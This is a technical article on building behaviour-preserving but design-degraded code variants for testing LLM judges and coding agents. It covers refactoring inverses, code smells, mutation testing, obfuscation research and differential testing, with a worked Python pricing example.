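# Making code designs worse on purpose without changing what the code does

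## What it means to worsen a design and keep the behaviour

Two programs can do the same job but differ in how hard they are to read, extend and repair. This difference comes from their design, meaning how each program divides its work among functions, classes and modules, and how those parts depend on one another. To test whether a programmer, a detection tool or a language model can tell good design from bad, researchers need two versions of a program that behave the same but differ in design. One way to get them is to take a reasonable program and make its design worse on purpose.

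The main hazard in worsening a design is introducing a bug. Suppose a tester spreads a shop's postage rules over several classes and accidentally drops the discount for orders over 50 euros. An LLM judge (a language model that scores code or chooses the better of two versions) could then pick the original nearly every time by spotting the missing discount, even if it can't judge design. The same problem arises with coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code in a repository over many steps. If an agent takes longer to add a feature to the worse version, it may have spent the extra steps on the bug.

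### The two conditions

A degraded variant is a version of a program whose design someone has made worse on purpose while its behaviour stays the same. It has to meet a behaviour condition and a design condition. At the public interface, meaning the functions and classes that outside code may use, the variant must do whatever the original does. And its design quality must be lower. Write P for the original, V for the variant, I for all the inputs and sequences of calls that the interface permits, obs(P, x) for everything a caller can observe when P runs on x, and Q for design quality. Then:

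$$\forall x \in I:\ \mathrm{obs}(V, x) = \mathrm{obs}(P, x) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(V) < Q(P)$$

The left half is exact once the tester has decided what I and obs include, but the right half is less precise than it looks because there is no agreed function Q.

In a minimal pair, the original and its variant differ only in the property under study. This is stricter than requiring a worse design with the same behaviour, because a variant can meet that requirement and still be twice as long as the original. A judge that favours short code will then appear to be judging design.

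The closest formal precedent is *Replacements and Replaceables* (Vinayakarao, Purandare and colleagues, 2021), which defines code variants as alternative implementations of the same job, one of which scores better on at least one desired property. A pair is "simple" if one version scores at least as well as the other on every property, and "complex" if each version scores better on at least one. A degraded variant ought to be the weaker half of a simple pair, but that can be hard to arrange. For example, copying a shared function into its three callers duplicates logic, but it also lets a reader see each caller's whole calculation in one place. A judge that prefers the copies may have weighed these effects differently from the tester.

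Vinayakarao and colleagues are more permissive about behaviour. They exclude buggy code but require only that each version be acceptable in its project, and one of their examples is a mathematical routine that is faster partly because it is less accurate. A degraded variant that returned slightly different numbers would fail the requirement to keep the behaviour.

### What "the same behaviour" covers

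The standard definition of preserving behaviour comes from William Opdyke's early work on refactoring. According to *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021), it says that the same set of input values should give the same set of output values before and after the change. To support this, Opdyke listed seven properties to check beforehand, including distinct class names and compatible signatures where a subclass redefines a function.

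A caller might notice more than the outputs, though. A variant could return the right postage but make four database queries where the original made one. Whether that counts as a change in behaviour depends on what the tester included in obs, and it is easy to leave that choice unstated. The Code Whisperer's essay *what is refactoring* traces much of the confusion about the term "refactoring" to the harmless-looking phrase "observable behavior".

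A test suite checks behaviour on only a sample of possible inputs. A function that takes one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a suite of forty tests checks forty of them. If both versions pass, they agree on those forty. Program equivalence is undecidable, as *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) notes, so no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. It is still possible to prove that particular transformations preserve behaviour, and testers also catch more differences by adding tests and comparing outputs directly.

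Many of the methods for changing code safely already exist, because programmers need them to improve code. In *Definition Of Refactoring*, Fowler (2004) describes a refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify" without changing its observable behaviour. Degrading a program also preserves its behaviour but makes it harder to understand and modify, so it isn't refactoring in his sense. "Restructuring" fits better, because Fowler uses it in *Refactoring Malapropism* for any rearrangement of the parts of a whole.

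The mechanics of refactoring can also be used to worsen a design. The refactoring called Extract Method takes an expression that appears in several places, moves it into one method and has each place call that method. Reversing it copies the expression back into each place. This reversal is a degradation operator once its conditions are stated. A degradation operator is a defined transformation that introduces one kind of design flaw, together with the conditions under which it leaves behaviour unchanged. One condition for reversing Extract Method is that the copied lines must not use a variable name that already means something else in the caller. Another is that no subclass overrides the method, since the original call would then have run different code.

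### Smells, and where the four flaws belong

Most complaints about design are based on two old ideas, coupling and cohesion. Coupling is how much one module depends on the details of another. Cohesion is how closely the parts of one module belong together. A postage calculator that reads the customer's address from a database record, column by column, is tightly coupled to the layout of that record. A class that computes postage, resets passwords and prints invoices has low cohesion. Designers generally want low coupling and high cohesion. Mäntylä's *A Taxonomy for "Bad Code Smells"* traces the preference for low coupling to a 1974 paper by Stevens and colleagues.

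A code smell is more concrete. It is a recognisable structure in code that suggests a design problem, though the code may work correctly. Kent Beck came up with the idea, and he and Fowler catalogued 22 smells in *Bad Smells in Code*, a chapter of Fowler's 1999 book *Refactoring*. SDSU's *Code Smells* (2001), a set of university course notes, lists them all. Some entries describe how code looks. Duplicated Code is the same structure in more than one place, and Large Class is a class that does too much, often with too many data fields. Other entries describe what happens when somebody edits the code. Divergent Change means that programmers keep altering one class for unrelated reasons, and Shotgun Surgery means that a single change requires small edits in many classes. Mäntylä later sorted the catalogue into five groups, including "couplers", the smells that concern coupling.

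Suryanarayana, Samarthyam and Sharma (2015), in *Design Smells*, started from principles instead. They found 283 references to structural design smells in the literature and cover 25 smells in their book, each filed under the principle that it harms most:

- Abstraction, which simplifies a thing by leaving out unnecessary detail and stating what is common and important, has seven smells.
- Encapsulation, which hides implementation details and variations, has four.
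- Modularisation, which aims at cohesive and loosely coupled parts, also has four.
- Hierarchy, which orders abstractions through techniques such as classification and generalisation, has ten.

Every name in the scheme is an adjective plus the principle, as in Leaky Encapsulation.

Four common flaws fit these catalogues to different degrees. Tight coupling means that one module depends heavily on another's details. A god class has many unrelated responsibilities. A leaky abstraction is an interface that forces its users to know the details it was meant to hide. Duplicated logic is the same rule written in several places, so a programmer who changes the rule must change every copy.

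| Flaw | 1999 catalogue | Grouping by principle |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Feature Envy, Inappropriate Intimacy, Message Chains | Modularisation: Broken, Cyclically-dependent and Hub-like Modularization |
| God class | Large Class, often with Divergent Change | Abstraction: Multifaceted Abstraction. Modularisation: Insufficient Modularization |
| Leaky abstraction | No exact entry; Inappropriate Intimacy is near | No exact entry; Leaky Encapsulation and Deficient Encapsulation are near |
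| Duplicated logic | Duplicated Code, with Shotgun Surgery as a symptom | Abstraction: Duplicate Abstraction. Hierarchy: Unfactored Hierarchy |

Tight coupling has several entries because code can become entangled in several ways. In Feature Envy, a method uses another class's data more than its own class's data. In Inappropriate Intimacy, two classes are tightly coupled to each other, and in Message Chains, one object reaches a distant one through a series of intermediaries. The god class is split between two entries. Multifaceted Abstraction concerns the number of responsibilities a class has, and Insufficient Modularization concerns the failure to break a class into parts of manageable size. A class can have either problem alone. Suryanarayana and colleagues cite Java's Calendar class as an example of Multifaceted Abstraction because it handles times as well as dates, but few people would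 call it a god class for that reason.

Leaky abstraction is hard to classify. The 1999 catalogue describes classes that rely too heavily on other classes' internals, but has no entry for interfaces that expose those internals. In the grouping by principle, the flaw belongs under encapsulation despite its name, and Leaky Encapsulation comes close. Taligent's *Encapsulation leakage*, a page from an older programming guide, describes the same problem. Internal details show through a class's interface, and each visible detail leaves less freedom to change the class later. But an abstraction can leak even when its signatures contain no internal details. For example, if a storage class works only when callers save records in a certain order, because of how its database links tables, callers still have to know about those tables. A tester who plants a "leaky abstraction" therefore has to specify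 which kind of leak it is.

Duplicated logic also covers slightly more than its nearest entry. Two programmers can write the same discount rule in quite different code, and a tool that looks for matching text would miss the duplication.

Suryanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. When data and methods that belong together end up in separate classes, one could blame a poor assignment of responsibilities (abstraction) or the tight coupling that results (modularisation). They choose modularisation because the design directly breaks that principle's technique of keeping related data and methods in one place. The overlap is also a practical problem for anyone building minimal pairs. A tester who merges four classes into one god class also removes the calls between them, so coupling between classes may go down while cohesion gets worse.

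### Why "worse" needs its own evidence

Adding a smell to code does not by itself show that the design is worse. Beck and Fowler decline to give precise criteria for when code needs refactoring, and hold that no set of metrics rivals "informed human intuition". They also note that some respected design patterns, such as Strategy and Visitor, break the rule behind Feature Envy on purpose. The Java library contains two nearly identical synchroniser classes, one for each of two number types. Suryanarayana and colleagues count this duplication as a smell, but explain that the programmers could not avoid it in Java.

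Human labels are also unreliable. *A systematic literature review on the code smells datasets and validation mechanisms* (Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 45 datasets of smelly code and describes identifying smells as inherently subjective. Most of the datasets include the God Class smell, but six of the smells in the 1999 catalogue appear in none of them.

Another kind of evidence would come from measuring the harm that poor design is supposed to do to people's work. Suryanarayana and colleagues list six qualities that smells harm: understandability, changeability, extensibility, reusability, testability and reliability. Most of these concern what happens when somebody next has to read, test or alter the code. At first, a degraded variant works exactly as the original does for its users, and the harm appears when someone next changes the postage rules. A convincing demonstration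 would therefore compare the time programmers or agents take, and the errors they make, when applying the same change to both versions. Ratings by experienced reviewers are weaker evidence, though still useful. Scores from a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it and reports rule violations or metrics) are easy to obtain but can be circular. If a tester chose the transformation because it raises a coupling score, a higher coupling score confirms only that the transformation ran.

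### Mutation testing, with the goal reversed

Software engineers have been altering programs on purpose for decades, for another reason. Mutation testing, which *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) dates to the 1970s, makes small faulty changes to a program to see whether its tests notice them. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant "kills" it. Take a function that adds up a list of prices:

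```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(prices):
        s = s + prices[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

A mutation tool might turn the plus sign in `s + prices[i]` into a minus. A test that expects `total([5])` to be 5 now gets −5 and kills the mutant. If the suite's only test calls `total([])`, both versions return 0, so the mutant survives, which shows that the tests can't detect this change.

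Suppose the tool replaces `<` with `!=` instead. The counter starts at zero and rises by one, so it always reaches the exact length of the list, and the loop stops at the same point as before. No test can kill this mutant, called an equivalent mutant, because it behaves like the original on every input.

Equivalent mutants are a nuisance in mutation testing. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) points out that the time a developer spends on one does nothing to improve the tests, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) still describes them as a major obstacle to industrial use. According to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), engineers at Meta added a language-model agent to their test-generation system to check mutants for equivalence, so that the system would not waste computation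 on mutants that no test can kill. *Cerebro* (2021) cites early research in which people misjudged the equivalence of about 20% of mutants.

Equivalent mutants, which are useless for testing, are the only mutants that can serve as degraded variants. Any mutant that a test can kill has changed the code's behaviour, as the missing discount did. Most equivalent mutants are unsuitable too, because they leave the design as it was. Swapping `<` for `!=` hardly makes the function harder to maintain. It is closer to a neutral edit, a change that alters neither behaviour nor design quality. Testers can use neutral edits as a control, because a judge that marks code down after one is reacting to something other than bad design.

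The reversal also makes it riskier to assume that a mutant is equivalent because no test kills it. *Cerebro* makes this assumption when a mutant survives both the developers' tests and automatically generated ones, although some survivors are "stubborn" mutants, which behave differently on inputs the tests never reached. A wrong guess makes a mutation testing score somewhat inaccurate, but in a degraded variant it leaves a hidden bug in code that is supposed to differ only in design. Such bugs are also more likely in a degraded variant, because a typical mutant changes a single operator, while building a god class means moving whole methods and their data, and each move could change what the program does.

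## One small program degraded in four ways

The program below is an invented example that prices orders for a shop. It is short enough to check every change by hand. A customer whose goods come to more than 3,000p gets 10% off, and the shop then adds 20% tax. All amounts are whole pence.

```python
class PriceCalculator:
    def discounted(self, goods):
        if goods > 3000:
            return goods - goods * 10 // 100
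        return goods

class StandardTax:
    def add(self, amount):
        return amount + amount * 20 // 100

class OrderRepository:
    def __init__(self, db):
        self.db = db

    def goods_total(self, order_id):
        rows = self.db.execute(
            "SELECT unit_pence, qty FROM lines WHERE order_id = ?", (order_id,))
        return sum(unit * qty for unit, qty in rows)

class OrderService:
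    def __init__(self, orders, prices, tax):
        self.orders = orders
        self.prices = prices
        self.tax = tax

    def _total(self, order_id):
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
        return self.tax.add(self.prices.discounted(goods))

    def quote(self, order_id):
        return self._total(order_id)

    def invoice(self, order_id):
        return f"Order {order_id}: {self._total(order_id)}p due"

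    def refund(self, order_id):
        return -self._total(order_id)

def make_service(db):
    return OrderService(OrderRepository(db), PriceCalculator(), StandardTax())
```

`PriceCalculator` contains the discount rule, and `StandardTax` contains the tax policy. Only `OrderRepository` depends on how the database stores an order. `OrderService` combines these parts, but the tax policy isn't fixed inside it. `make_service` passes one in, a practice called dependency injection. By Python convention, the underscore in `_total` marks a method that code outside the class shouldn't call.

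There is one test:

```python
import sqlite3

def test_quote():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE lines (order_id, unit_pence, qty)")
    db.execute("INSERT INTO lines VALUES (7, 2000, 2)")
    assert make_service(db).quote(7) == 4320
```

Order 7 has two items at 2,000p each, so the goods cost 4,000p. The discount takes off 400p, and 20% tax on the remaining 3,600p adds 720p, for a total of 4,320p.

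Before degrading a program, a tester has to decide what must stay the same. Here the public interface is `make_service` plus the methods `quote`, `invoice` and `refund`, and the observable behaviour is what those methods return. Extra database queries don't count as a change in behaviour. Each variant below applies one operator to the original program, so it has one planted flaw.

### Tight coupling: the service creates its own tax policy

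```python
# before
    def __init__(self, orders, prices, tax):
        self.orders = orders
        self.prices = prices
        self.tax = tax

# after
    def __init__(self, orders, prices):
        self.orders = orders
        self.prices = prices
        self.tax = StandardTax()
```

`make_service` drops its third argument, and the rest of the program is unchanged. The operator undoes dependency injection, so `OrderService` now depends on one named class instead of working with any object that has a suitable `add` method.

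Behaviour is unchanged only if all code that builds an `OrderService` was already passing in a plain `StandardTax`. Creating the tax policy must also have no side effects. A policy that downloaded the current rates on creation would now do so at a different time, and perhaps more often. No other code may hold the same tax object and alter it later, because the change would no longer reach the service.

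Tests are where this operator most easily goes wrong. Programmers often pass in a substitute object so that they can check one thing at a time. With the same database as before, this test checks the discount without the tax:

```python
class NoTax:
    def add(self, amount):
        return amount

def test_discount_alone(db):
    service = OrderService(OrderRepository(db), PriceCalculator(), NoTax())
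    assert service.quote(7) == 3600
```

The test passes on the original program. On the variant, it stops with an error because the constructor no longer accepts a third argument. If the tester keeps the parameter but ignores its value, the test runs and gets 4,320 instead of 3,600. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies both forms to Java projects.

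Whether the variant has changed its behaviour depends on what counts as its interface. If the constructor is part of it, the variant fails the behaviour condition. If only `make_service` is, the variant passes, but the tester has to rewrite or delete `test_discount_alone`, and each lost test leaves less evidence that nothing else changed. The broken test is also good evidence that the design got worse, because it is now hard to check the discount separately from the tax.

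### God class: the service absorbs its neighbours

```python
# after: PriceCalculator and OrderRepository are gone
class OrderService:
    def __init__(self, db, tax):
        self.db = db
        self.tax = tax

    def discounted(self, goods):
        if goods > 3000:
            return goods - goods * 10 // 100
        return goods

    def goods_total(self, order_id):
        rows = self.db.execute(
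            "SELECT unit_pence, qty FROM lines WHERE order_id = ?", (order_id,))
        return sum(unit * qty for unit, qty in rows)

    def _total(self, order_id):
        goods = self.goods_total(order_id)
        return self.tax.add(self.discounted(goods))

    # quote, invoice and refund as before
```

The Extract Class refactoring moves some of a class's work into a new class. The table in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Inverses for Refactorings* lists Inline Class as the inverse of Extract Class. The variant above applies Inline Class twice.

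The merged class is too small to call a god class. It is 21 lines long, so a reader can take it all in at once, and some reviewers would prefer it to the original. Industrial Logic's *Smells to Refactorings* (2005) repeats Fowler and Beck's warning that too many instance variables are a sign of Large Class, but the merged class has only two, while the original service has three.

Merging classes risks name clashes. If both classes had a method called `load`, Python would silently keep whichever definition came later in the merged class. Code elsewhere may also create a `PriceCalculator` directly or check whether an object is one, and that code would fail.

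Shared state is harder to spot. Suppose the discount goes only to the first hundred customers, and the calculator keeps the count. The web shop and the telephone desk each have an `OrderService`, and both use the same calculator object. After the merge, each service has its own counter, so the two together can give two hundred discounts. A test that uses only one service would not detect the change. Each object the service absorbs must therefore either have no changeable state or belong to that service alone.

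### Leaky abstraction: the repository returns raw rows

```python
# before, in OrderService
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)

# after, in OrderRepository
    def rows(self, order_id):
        return self.db.execute(
            "SELECT * FROM lines WHERE order_id = ?", (order_id,)).fetchall()

# after, in OrderService
        goods = sum(row[1] * row[2] for row in self.orders.rows(order_id))
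```

The repository used to return the total price of the goods in an order. Now it returns raw rows from the table, and the caller must know that the price is in column 1 and the quantity in column 2 (counting from zero). The SQL is still in the repository, so at a glance the database still looks hidden from the caller.

No entry in the refactoring catalogue matches this operator exactly. Mechanically, it reverses Move Method, because it moves the multiplication from the class that owns the data to the class that uses it. It is closer in spirit to reversing Hide Delegate, in which a class offers its own method so that callers needn't reach through it to another object. Refactoring.Guru's *Hide Delegate* explains that the less client code has to know about the relationships between objects, the easier the program is to change. The page also notes that a class with too many forwarding methods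 becomes a needless go-between, and programmers then apply the inverse, Remove Middle Man, to improve the design.

Behaviour stays the same only if every caller interprets the rows exactly as the repository did. Callers must also be able to read the rows more than once, which is why the code calls `fetchall()`. Without that call, `rows` returns a database cursor, which delivers each row only once. The service reads the rows once, so `test_quote` would still pass. But a caller that loops once to count the items and again to add up the prices would get no rows the second time and total the order at 0p.

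Returning a list creates another risk if the repository keeps the list in memory to save queries. Two callers could then receive the same list, and if one removes a gift item before printing, the other would charge too little. The original had neither problem because it returned a plain number.

### Duplicated logic: three copies of the discount

```python
# after: PriceCalculator and _total are gone
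    def quote(self, order_id):
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
        if goods > 3000:
            goods = goods - goods * 10 // 100
        return self.tax.add(goods)

    def invoice(self, order_id):
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
        if goods > 3000:
            goods = goods - goods * 10 // 100
        return f"Order {order_id}: {self.tax.add(goods)}p due"

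    def refund(self, order_id):
        goods = self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
        if goods > 3000:
            goods = goods - goods * 10 // 100
        return -self.tax.add(goods)
```

This variant applies Inline Method, the inverse of Extract Method, to `discounted` and then to `_total`. *Specific Refactorings*, a page on Oberlin College's computer science site, lists a descriptive name for the extracted code as a benefit of Extract Method. The variant loses that name, so a reader of `refund` has to work out that the `if` statement is the bulk discount.

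Besides the conditions about variable names and overriding subclasses, which apply to any inlining, the tester has to watch for functions with side effects. `discounted` uses its argument several times. A careless operator might paste the caller's expression into each of those places:

```python
        if self.orders.goods_total(order_id) > 3000:
            goods = (self.orders.goods_total(order_id)
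                     - self.orders.goods_total(order_id) * 10 // 100)
```

In this program, the answer stays the same, but the code makes two extra database queries. If `goods_total` also reserved the stock on every call, one quote would reserve the goods three times. The variant above avoids this by storing the result in a variable first.

Writing each copy a little differently can introduce a bug. A tester might do this partly because real duplicates tend to drift apart and partly because identical ones are easy for a tool to find. Suppose the tester puts `goods * 90 // 100` in `refund`. For goods of 4,000p that gives 3,600p, as before. For 3,005p it gives 2,704p instead of 2,705p, because `//` rounds down and the two formulas round at different points. After tax the customer pays 3,246p and gets back 3,244p. The only test doesn't call `refund`, and it would pass with the new formula in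 `quote` too, so the tester gets no warning that the degraded variant has a bug.

### One change request, five versions

Now the shop raises the discount threshold from 3,000p to 5,000p. An order of 4,000p no longer qualifies, so its total becomes 4,800p, and every version needs that new figure in its test. The table leaves out the test and blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | Lines to edit for the new threshold | A change that the flaw makes harder |
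|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 1 | |
| Tight coupling | 31 | 1 | Run a tax-free shop beside the first |
| God class | 26 | 1 | Read some orders from a supplier's file |
| Leaky abstraction | 30 | 1 | Put a new column in the middle of the table |
| Duplicated logic | 31 | 3 | Raise the threshold |

Only the duplicated version takes more work, because each of the others keeps the threshold in one place. The task doesn't test the other versions' flaws, so a tester who gave programmers or coding agents only this task might conclude that those flaws are harmless.

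Other requests expose the other flaws. To run a tax-free shop beside the first, a programmer working on the original writes a `NoTax` class, builds another service with it and edits no existing line. In the tightly coupled version she first has to put the constructor parameter back, which means editing three lines, including the one in `make_service`. To read some orders from a file, she can write another class with a `goods_total` method and pass it to the original service. In the god class, the database query is part of the service, so she has to take it out or work around it. (Python would let her override one method in a subclass, which edits nothing but leaves the shop with two services to maintain. Edit counts depend on how tidy the programmer is.)

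The leak causes a bug when someone rebuilds the database table with a product code before the price. The original's query selects its columns by name, so it still works. In the leaky version, `row[1]` is now the product code and `row[2]` is the price. With a product code of 501 and a single order line, the service multiplies 501 by 2,000 and quotes over £10,000 for two items. The fix changes only one line here because only `_total` reads the rows, but it would change ten lines if there were ten callers.

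So for each flaw, a useful set of change requests includes one that the flaw should make harder and at least one that it shouldn't. Raising the threshold is a good control for the coupled version. If agents also take longer to make that change in the coupled version, something other than the planted coupling is slowing them down.

With three copies, a programmer can also miss one. Suppose she updates `quote` and `invoice` but overlooks `refund`. A customer who pays 4,800p and returns the goods gets back only 4,320p, because `refund` still subtracts a discount he never received. The updated test passes because it calls only `quote`. It would have caught the mistake if she had overlooked `quote` instead. The degraded variant had no bug when the tester finished making it, but its design let the next programmer introduce one that she couldn't have introduced in the original.

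Compare this with a true bug. In the original program, change "above 3,000p" to "at or above 3,000p":

```python
        if goods >= 3000:
```

A customer whose goods cost exactly 3,000p now pays 3,240p instead of 3,600p. The program is as easy to read and extend as before, and raising the threshold still takes one edit. This variant keeps the original's design but changes its behaviour, so it is no use for testing design judgement. `test_quote` gives the same result for both versions, because an order of 4,000p gets the discount either way. A test with goods of exactly 3,000p would show the difference.

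### Where degradation operators come from

Refactoring catalogues are the richest source of ways to worsen a design, because each entry describes the steps and many have a named inverse. *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992) dealt with automating such steps. Modern programming editors carry out many of them on request, so a tester can often make a degraded variant by choosing "inline" from a menu.

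But reversing a refactoring doesn't always make code worse. Extract Method and Inline Method are both in the catalogue, and programmers use either one to improve code. Fowler (1999) also lists both replacing delegation with inheritance and its inverse as refactorings. O'Reilly's table lists Move Method as its own inverse, since the mechanics are the same in both directions and only the destination matters. Inlining a helper that has one caller and a vague name may well improve the code, but inlining the discount rule into three methods degrades it because the shop expects all three to agree. An operator therefore needs conditions about design as well as behaviour. For duplicated logic, the condition might be that the method has at least two callers and contains a rule they must share.

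Mutation tools apply small rewriting rules called mutation operators, such as "replace `>` with `>=`". The tool finds every place where a rule fits and makes one altered program for each. A degradation tool can work the same way, using the conditions to filter the matches. For example, it could look for every constructor parameter that only ever receives objects of one class, check that creating such an object has no side effects, and produce one tightly coupled variant per match.

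Obfuscation comes closest to what a tester wants. It is meant to make a program hard to understand while keeping it working, so that rivals and attackers can't easily copy or tamper with it. *A large study on the effect of code obfuscation* (Ceccato, Capiluppi and colleagues, 2014) describes it as working in the opposite direction to refactoring. Much obfuscation only scrambles names or the order of instructions, but some of it degrades the design.

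The best worked-out case is a method for merging classes in Java. Naumovich, Yalcin and colleagues (2004), in *Class coalescence for obfuscation of object-oriented software*, a patent application, set out these steps:

1. Copy the program and create a new class to replace two old ones.
2. Move the constructors, methods and fields of both into it. Where two methods or two fields clash, rename one. Where two constructors clash, give one an extra parameter that has no purpose.
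3. Make the new class as widely visible as the more visible of the old ones.
4. Replace every use of the old classes with the new one, and delete them.

The example merges classes for personal cars, trucks and buses into a single `Car`. To create a truck, a programmer must then supply both its load capacity and a passenger count that the program never uses.

Naumovich and colleagues also state when this is safe. They call two programs functionally equivalent if a user, whether a person or another program, can't detect a difference in what they do, ignoring time and memory. The merge does change memory use. One car, one truck and one bus had six fields between them before it and twelve after. The basic method covers only "simple" classes, which aren't abstract or nested inside another class, implement no interfaces, extend only Java's universal base class, and override none of its methods.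 For such classes they argue by induction on the number of statements executed. If every object and variable matches its counterpart after some number of statements, it still matches after one more, whatever kind of statement comes next. The merge therefore preserves behaviour on all inputs, which no test suite could establish.

The excluded cases require extra steps. If trucks and buses both implement an interface with a `getId` method, and the program calls `getId` on a mixed list of them, the version that runs depends on the object, so renaming one method would break the program. Naumovich and colleagues instead add a field that records which class each object originally belonged to, and an `if` statement that picks the matching code. If one class inherits from the other through intermediate classes, those have to be merged too. Their prototype couldn't merge Java's library classes, which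 ruled out pairs such as a dialog window and a drop-down list, whose nearest shared ancestor is in the library.

Their method merges the classes but, unlike the god class in the shop, keeps the objects separate. A calculator shared by two services would still be one object with one counter, so the hazard with the hundred discounts wouldn't arise. But the resulting code would look odd, because a service object would hold other objects of its own class, one acting as the calculator and one as the repository. A tester who wants code that a hurried programmer might plausibly have written has to merge the objects too, and then check for shared state.

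The main difficulty with borrowing from obfuscators is that the result may not look like code a person would plausibly write. Naumovich and colleagues suggest replacing the name `Car` with `C` and the method names with single letters, and a judge could pick out the original from the names alone. They also worry that an analysis tool could detect that a class was merged from two, because its fields and methods fall into two unconnected groups. Saad and colleagues look for this same separation as evidence that their merged classes lack cohesion. A god class that grew over years in a real company would probably have more connections between its parts and be harder to split.

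Another design obfuscation, class hierarchy flattening, removes as many inheritance relations as possible. *A novel obfuscation*, the paper that introduced it, reports that it hinders both people and analysis tools on real Java programs, with limited overhead. In ordinary development, though, removing needless inheritance can be good design.

Nor do obfuscators' own measurements settle whether the design got worse. Ceccato and colleagues applied 44 obfuscations to 18 Java applications, over four million lines in total, and recorded ten metrics of complexity, modularity and size. They express each effect as "potency". For a program P, its obfuscated version P′ and a metric M, averaged over all classes:

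$$\text{potency} = \frac{M(P')}{M(P)} - 1$$

A potency of 0.10 is a 10% rise. Their Inliner, which replaces calls to some methods with copies of the code, is close to the duplication operator above. It raised average branching complexity by 9% and lines per class by 10%, which are small increases for a change that can multiply the work of the next edit. Twelve of the obfuscations had no significant effect on any modularity metric, including one that directly undermines encapsulation by making a class's private fields public. Splitting classes into spurious pieces lowered measured coupling by 37% and lack of cohesion by 84%, as if the design had improved.

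These averages may be misleading. One obfuscation only reorders a table of constants inside the compiled file and is described as leaving the code unchanged, yet average complexity drops by 16% and average class size by 19%. The likely reason is that the tools failed on some applications, so the "before" and "after" averages come from different sets of programs. The same problem may account for part of the 37%. It is less likely to explain why the metrics missed the public fields, since none of the ten measures whether fields are private.

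### How much damage to do

All the variants of the shop program are mildly degraded. A tester can degrade the design further by making one flaw more severe or by introducing several.

Severity is easiest to control when the flaw comes in countable units. Duplicated logic can have two copies or twenty. A leak is slight if the repository returns pairs of price and quantity, and worse if it returns whole rows in the table's own layout, as above. A god class can absorb more or fewer classes. Naumovich and colleagues made a series of god classes from a program with about 100 classes. The first version merged two classes, the next merged three, and so on for 20 versions. They timed every version and found little slowdown, and a few ran faster. They didn't ask anyone to read the code, so they didn't measure the harm to a maintainer. Saad and colleagues vary severity in a similar way, by drawing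 methods from one to nine unrelated classes.

A series is worth the extra work because it can separate the flaw's effect from accidental differences between variants. If agents need more steps with each additional copy of the discount rule, the copies are a better explanation than some peculiarity of one variant. However, adding copies can also make the program longer. The duplicated version of the shop program happens to have the same 31 lines as the original because the deleted class offsets the copies, but a fourth copy would make it longer than the original.

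At the low end of the scale, a variant may not be worse at all, as with the 21-line god class. At the high end, it is obviously worse but unlike anything in a normal repository, so a judge that rejects it has shown only that it can recognise extremely bad code. Variants in the middle are more informative, but the tester also most needs independent evidence that they are worse.

Planting several flaws makes a variant more like neglected code, but the flaws interact. If the shop program has both the leak and the duplication, each of the three methods interprets the database rows itself. Putting a new column in the middle of the table then requires editing three lines, compared with one for the leak alone and none for the duplication alone. In other combinations, one flaw removes another. If the service creates its own `StandardTax` and a later operator merges `StandardTax` into the service,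 the service no longer has a separate tax class to be coupled to. The order also matters, because an operator that looks for injected dependencies will find no tax policy to work on after the merge.

Ceccato and colleagues saw something similar when they compared combined obfuscations with their parts. The most aggressive configuration of one commercial tool raised average complexity by 93%, while its control-flow setting alone raised it by 115%. The light configuration raised complexity by 31%, though most of its settings raised it by 64% when used alone. Lines per class did build up in the aggressive configuration, which raised them by 46%, while no single setting raised them by more than 30%. The dose of a combined variant therefore has to be measured on the finished code, because adding up the doses of its parts can overestimate or underestimate it.

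Combining flaws also makes a judge's preference harder to explain. If a judge prefers the original to a version with all four flaws, it may be responding only to the repeated `if` statements. The tester needs single-flaw variants to find out which flaw it responded to. Testing every combination of the four flaws takes 16 versions of the program, including the original, and the tester has to check that each of the 15 degraded versions still behaves like the original.

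## Checking that the behaviour has not changed

Testers usually have to work out the right answer for each test by hand. For a degraded variant, the right answer is whatever the original program returns, so testers can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. This method is called differential testing.

### How SafeRefactor compares two versions

SafeRefactor is a differential testing tool for Java. Soares, Gheyi and Serey, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, present it as a way to catch refactorings that go wrong, but its method applies equally to changes that make a design worse. It takes these steps:

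1. Compile the changed program, and stop if that fails.
2. Find the methods that both versions share. A method counts as shared only if its full name, parameter types, return type, access modifier and declared exceptions all match.
3. Generate random tests for the shared methods, for two seconds by default.
4. Run the tests on the original and then on the changed program.
5. Report a change in behaviour if any test passes on one version and fails on the other.

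Soares, Gheyi and Massoni, in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, show it catching a fault in Eclipse, a widely used programming editor. When they used Eclipse 3.7 to move the method `m` from class B up to its parent class A, it produced this:

```java
// before
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }
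    public int test() { return m(); }
}

// after
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
    int m() { return this.k(); }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    public int test() { return m(); }
}
```

In the original, `super.k()` always runs A's version of `k`, so `test` returns 1. After the move, the program still compiles, but `this.k()` runs B's version because the object is a B, so `test` returns 2. SafeRefactor can't compare `m` directly because its full name has changed, but it can compare `test`, which calls `m`. The tool generated 78 tests within two seconds, and 64 of them passed on the original but failed on the new version.

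Soares and colleagues also tried SafeRefactor on refactorings that developers had made, and believed to be safe, in seven real programs of 3,000 to 100,000 lines. SafeRefactor found two compilation errors and one change in behaviour. The change in behaviour was in the drawing program JHotDraw, and the existing tests had missed it. On a catalogue of refactorings known to be faulty, the tool caught every change in behaviour but one.

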